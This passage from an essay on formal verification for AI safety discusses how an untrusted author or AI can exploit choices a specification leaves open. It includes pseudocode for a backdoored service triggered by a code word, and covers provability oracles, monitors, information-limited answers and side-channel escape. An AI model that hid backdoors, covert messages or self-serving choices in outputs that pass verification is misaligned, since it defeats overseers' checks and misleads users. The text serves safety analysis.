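It works much less well against the service's own author. If the answer is a 64-bit number with a sign, there are 2^63 - 1 positive values to choose from, so the author has almost 63 bits of free choice in every answer. The program could return part of a password instead of the sum. It could even let an attacker in deliberately:

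```
serve(request):
  if request contains the author's code word and a program q:
      r = result of running q for at most 1,000,000 steps
      if r > 0, return r
      otherwise return 1
  return the sum of the numbers in request
```

Here `q` is written in a small language that can only calculate. The service always finishes and returns a positive number, so it meets the specification. Yet anyone who knows the code word can run searches on the user's computer and receive the results. The third step of the argument fails because the attacker can choose the calculation but can't make the service return zero.

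So the argument rules out an intruder with full freedom, but not an author whose program chooses only among permitted outputs. It is still valuable for programs by honest authors, who are very unlikely to create this kind of entry point by accident.

A specification that requires the exact sum and forbids other effects makes the entrance useless. Chlipala's three path specifications exclude code injection equally well, but they also differ in how much choice they leave the author. In the town with 200 junctions, a specification that accepts any list of ten junctions on the map lets the author choose 10 × log2(200), or about 76, bits of the output. One that requires a shortest route leaves a choice only when several routes tie for shortest.

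Chlipala recognizes that specifications can miss things, such as timing leaks. His *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* asks readers to imagine their worst enemy making the choices that a specification leaves open, and notes that in AI safety an inscrutable superintelligence might make them. Such an enemy is a better model of an untrusted author than an intruder is.

In his essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Chlipala imagines AI agents that trade program modules without trusting each other. A digital signature shows who supplied a module, but not whether it is safe. In the event-stream incident, a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that appeared only in specific circumstances related to bitcoin. A signature from the new maintainer would have been genuine. Chlipala recommends that the recipient check a proof about the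 module itself, but warns that a proof of the wrong property may give a false sense of security. A proof of memory safety, the main guarantee in early proof-carrying code, would not have ruled out this attack, because ordinary JavaScript programs are already memory-safe.

More recently, Chlipala has argued that organizations should routinely regenerate all their code from formal specifications, without people auditing the code. This would make it easy to apply a new security requirement everywhere. It would also give an untrusted author a new set of choices each time. The menu of deterministic behaviours described earlier limits the author to one choice, but regenerating the program every week would allow 52 a year unless the user requires the same behaviour as before.

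### Between the specification and the world

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes four levels: the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. Proving a program correct shows only that the implementation meets the specification.

Another critic, Andrew Dickson, is sceptical about guarantees for systems that act in the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly, but they had no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not make the software fail. Dickson also expects AI to help much more with finding proofs than with modelling the world and writing specifications, which he considers among the harder parts of the work.

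Most of this objection matters little for a program that sorts hotel offers, because price order is a mathematical property that the user can specify exactly. The objection is much stronger for a program that plans the construction of a warehouse or controls a machine, because the specification has to define which effects on the world are harmful.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model of the world can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound whether the real temperature is 20 or 45. Similarly, a proof that a program takes at most 10,000 steps is sound even if the program usually takes 2,000.

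This is a good answer to the demand for perfect models, but soundness is hard to achieve when an untrusted author has a strong reason to look for what a model omits. Meltdown showed that if a model of a processor omits the cache, claims based on it about what other programs can observe may be false.

The reply also proposes a monitor that compares the running system with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative controller if they differ. The monitor could catch a model that is wrong about temperatures, but it wouldn't catch a program that lists hotels that pay commission first among equally priced offers, because the model permits that order.

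The reply suggests making specifications easier to write by describing which states a system must not enter, instead of everything people value. AI tools could help by generating surprising implications and counterexamples, while people keep the models readable and don't leave the modelling entirely to AI. The approach suits fields with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The reply doesn't recommend it for chatbots and excludes AI systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles. This second limit is sensible because such a system might find side channels that nobody has modelled.

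Some advocates of formal methods claim only that a proof ensures that code meets its specification. They say attackers can still exploit side channels and mismatches between the specification and the real world. They would therefore use verification as one of several layers of protection, and would confine an untrusted AI so that it can affect the world only through code that it has proven correct. They concede that a superintelligence could probably escape through a side channel, but expect AI to become extremely good at proofs before it becomes that dangerous.

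Several layers of protection help against a hidden optimizer only if they check different things. A second proof of the same postcondition adds almost nothing. A sandbox without a network connection is more useful, because it blocks messages even if the specification doesn't forbid them.

### Limiting the AI to one bit

Critics have also worried that an AI could hide dangerous effects in a correct solution. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI could then only give the one correct answer or decline to answer, so its choice would convey at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, the user could accept an upper limit on the information in the AI's choice.

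*Djinnlang* requires a unique output for every input, but many programs produce the same outputs, and the AI can still choose among them. To limit the AI's choice to one bit, the user would have to require a unique program, for instance by asking for the alphabetically first one that meets the specification. Proving that no earlier program meets it would usually be hopeless. It is more practical to ask the AI for the answer itself, such as the sorted list, and check that.

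The strictest version of this idea is a provability oracle. It comes from a thought experiment in which people keep restricting an AI until it seems safe. They first allow it only to answer questions, then seal it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and finally let it send only a few bits. Even a few bits could be harmful if people ask which of two policies is better, because the AI could recommend whichever serves its own aims.

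In the final design, people choose a mathematical statement in advance, and the AI looks for a proof of it from the standard axioms of set theory. A simple checker receives the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and is then destroyed. Nobody sees the proof. If the checker is sound, the AI can't produce a 1 for an unprovable statement. It can only withhold a proof it has found, so a 0 doesn't mean the statement is false. The time of the answer could also carry information, but the checker can prevent this by always reporting at a fixed time.

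The objection to this design is that it seems safe but is nearly useless. Researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, since much of their work is finding the right statement. Someone who needs software could ask whether a program exists that meets a given specification, but an answer of 1 would not give them the program. If the AI may suggest statements or supply the program, it has many more ways to influence people.

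A related proposal gets more out of the AI by accepting any answer that comes with a checkable certificate. For a timetable, the certificate can be the timetable itself, because a checker can quickly confirm that no two classes clash. There may be many valid timetables, so the user asks for the first one in a fixed order. If timetables are strings of 1,000 bits, the user can find it with yes-or-no questions:

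1. Is there a valid timetable whose first bit is 0? If so, keep the 0. If not, the first bit must be 1, provided that a valid timetable exists at all.
2. Is there a valid timetable that begins with the bits found so far, followed by a 0?
3. Repeat until all 1,000 bits are known.

The AI can prove a "yes" by showing the checker a suitable timetable. To prove a "no", it has to show that none exists, which is usually much harder. Interactive proofs can help by having the checker ask the AI a series of random questions, which the AI would almost certainly fail if its claim were false. In principle, this works for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes extremely long. It is unclear how much extra work the AI would have to do.

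Each accepted answer is then the only correct one, but the AI can still refuse to answer. If the user stops at the first refusal, the AI can only choose which of the 1,000 questions to refuse, if any. That gives it 1,001 options, or about 10 bits of information. If the user asks something else after each refusal, the AI can convey up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 questions, and it may be able to steer the user towards a plan of its own. The user can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what to ask after each possible reply.

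A forced answer can also be harmful. If the specification doesn't forbid it, the alphabetically first timetable might give one teacher six classes in a row. But the AI did not pick this timetable to cause trouble. The harm is accidental, as it would be with an honest author, rather than the result of an adversary choosing which gap in the specification to exploit.

These proposals give up different amounts of usefulness:

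| What the user accepts | What the AI can choose | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on a theorem fixed in advance | Whether to supply a proof | An answer to a question already stated exactly |
| The only correct answer | Whether to answer | A solution to a task with one right answer |
| Any answer that passes the check | Any permitted answer | A solution to a task with many acceptable answers |
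| A program that meets an input-output specification | Permitted outputs, other effects and internal computation | Software for repeated use |

In general, the less information an AI's output can carry, the less useful it is. But when a task has only one correct answer, that answer can be a million digits long and very useful, even though the AI chooses only whether to give it. To get this safety, the user has to state the task precisely enough to allow only one answer, which people can do for sorting but not for most of what they want from advanced AI.

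### Proof-carrying output

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea of proof-carrying code to individual answers. In proof-carrying output, an AI returns an answer together with a machine-checkable proof that it follows published rules. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a condition φ that a computer can always decide. For a signed input x and an output y,

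```
y is compliant for x  exactly when  φ(x, y) = 1
```

This is an input-output specification for a single case. The user doesn't have to trust, or even receive, the program that produced the answer. That removes the risk of running an unread program, but the AI can still choose among the outputs that φ accepts.

Before acting on the answer, the user runs an independent checker and records a cryptographic commitment to the query, specification, output, proof, checker version and time in an unalterable ledger. The commitment hides its contents until an audit, when the user reveals the proof. Nobody can then plausibly deny which answer the user relied on or which rules the checker applied.

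Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, autonomous vehicles' compliance with rules, and the transparency of recommendations. The AI probably has much more freedom in some of these than in others. A tax calculation normally has one correct result, which leaves the AI little choice, but there may be many compliant recommendations. A system could consistently choose the ones that benefit its developer and still produce a valid proof each time.

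The ledger doesn't prevent this, but an auditor with access to thousands of recorded answers could check whether the same company keeps coming first. A skilled adversary might still hide the pattern by favouring the company only slightly, or only when the gain is large.

Avni and colleagues explicitly exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification. Within these limits, the method can show that an answer complies with the published rules. The authority that writes the rules determines whether they leave room for somebody else's aims.
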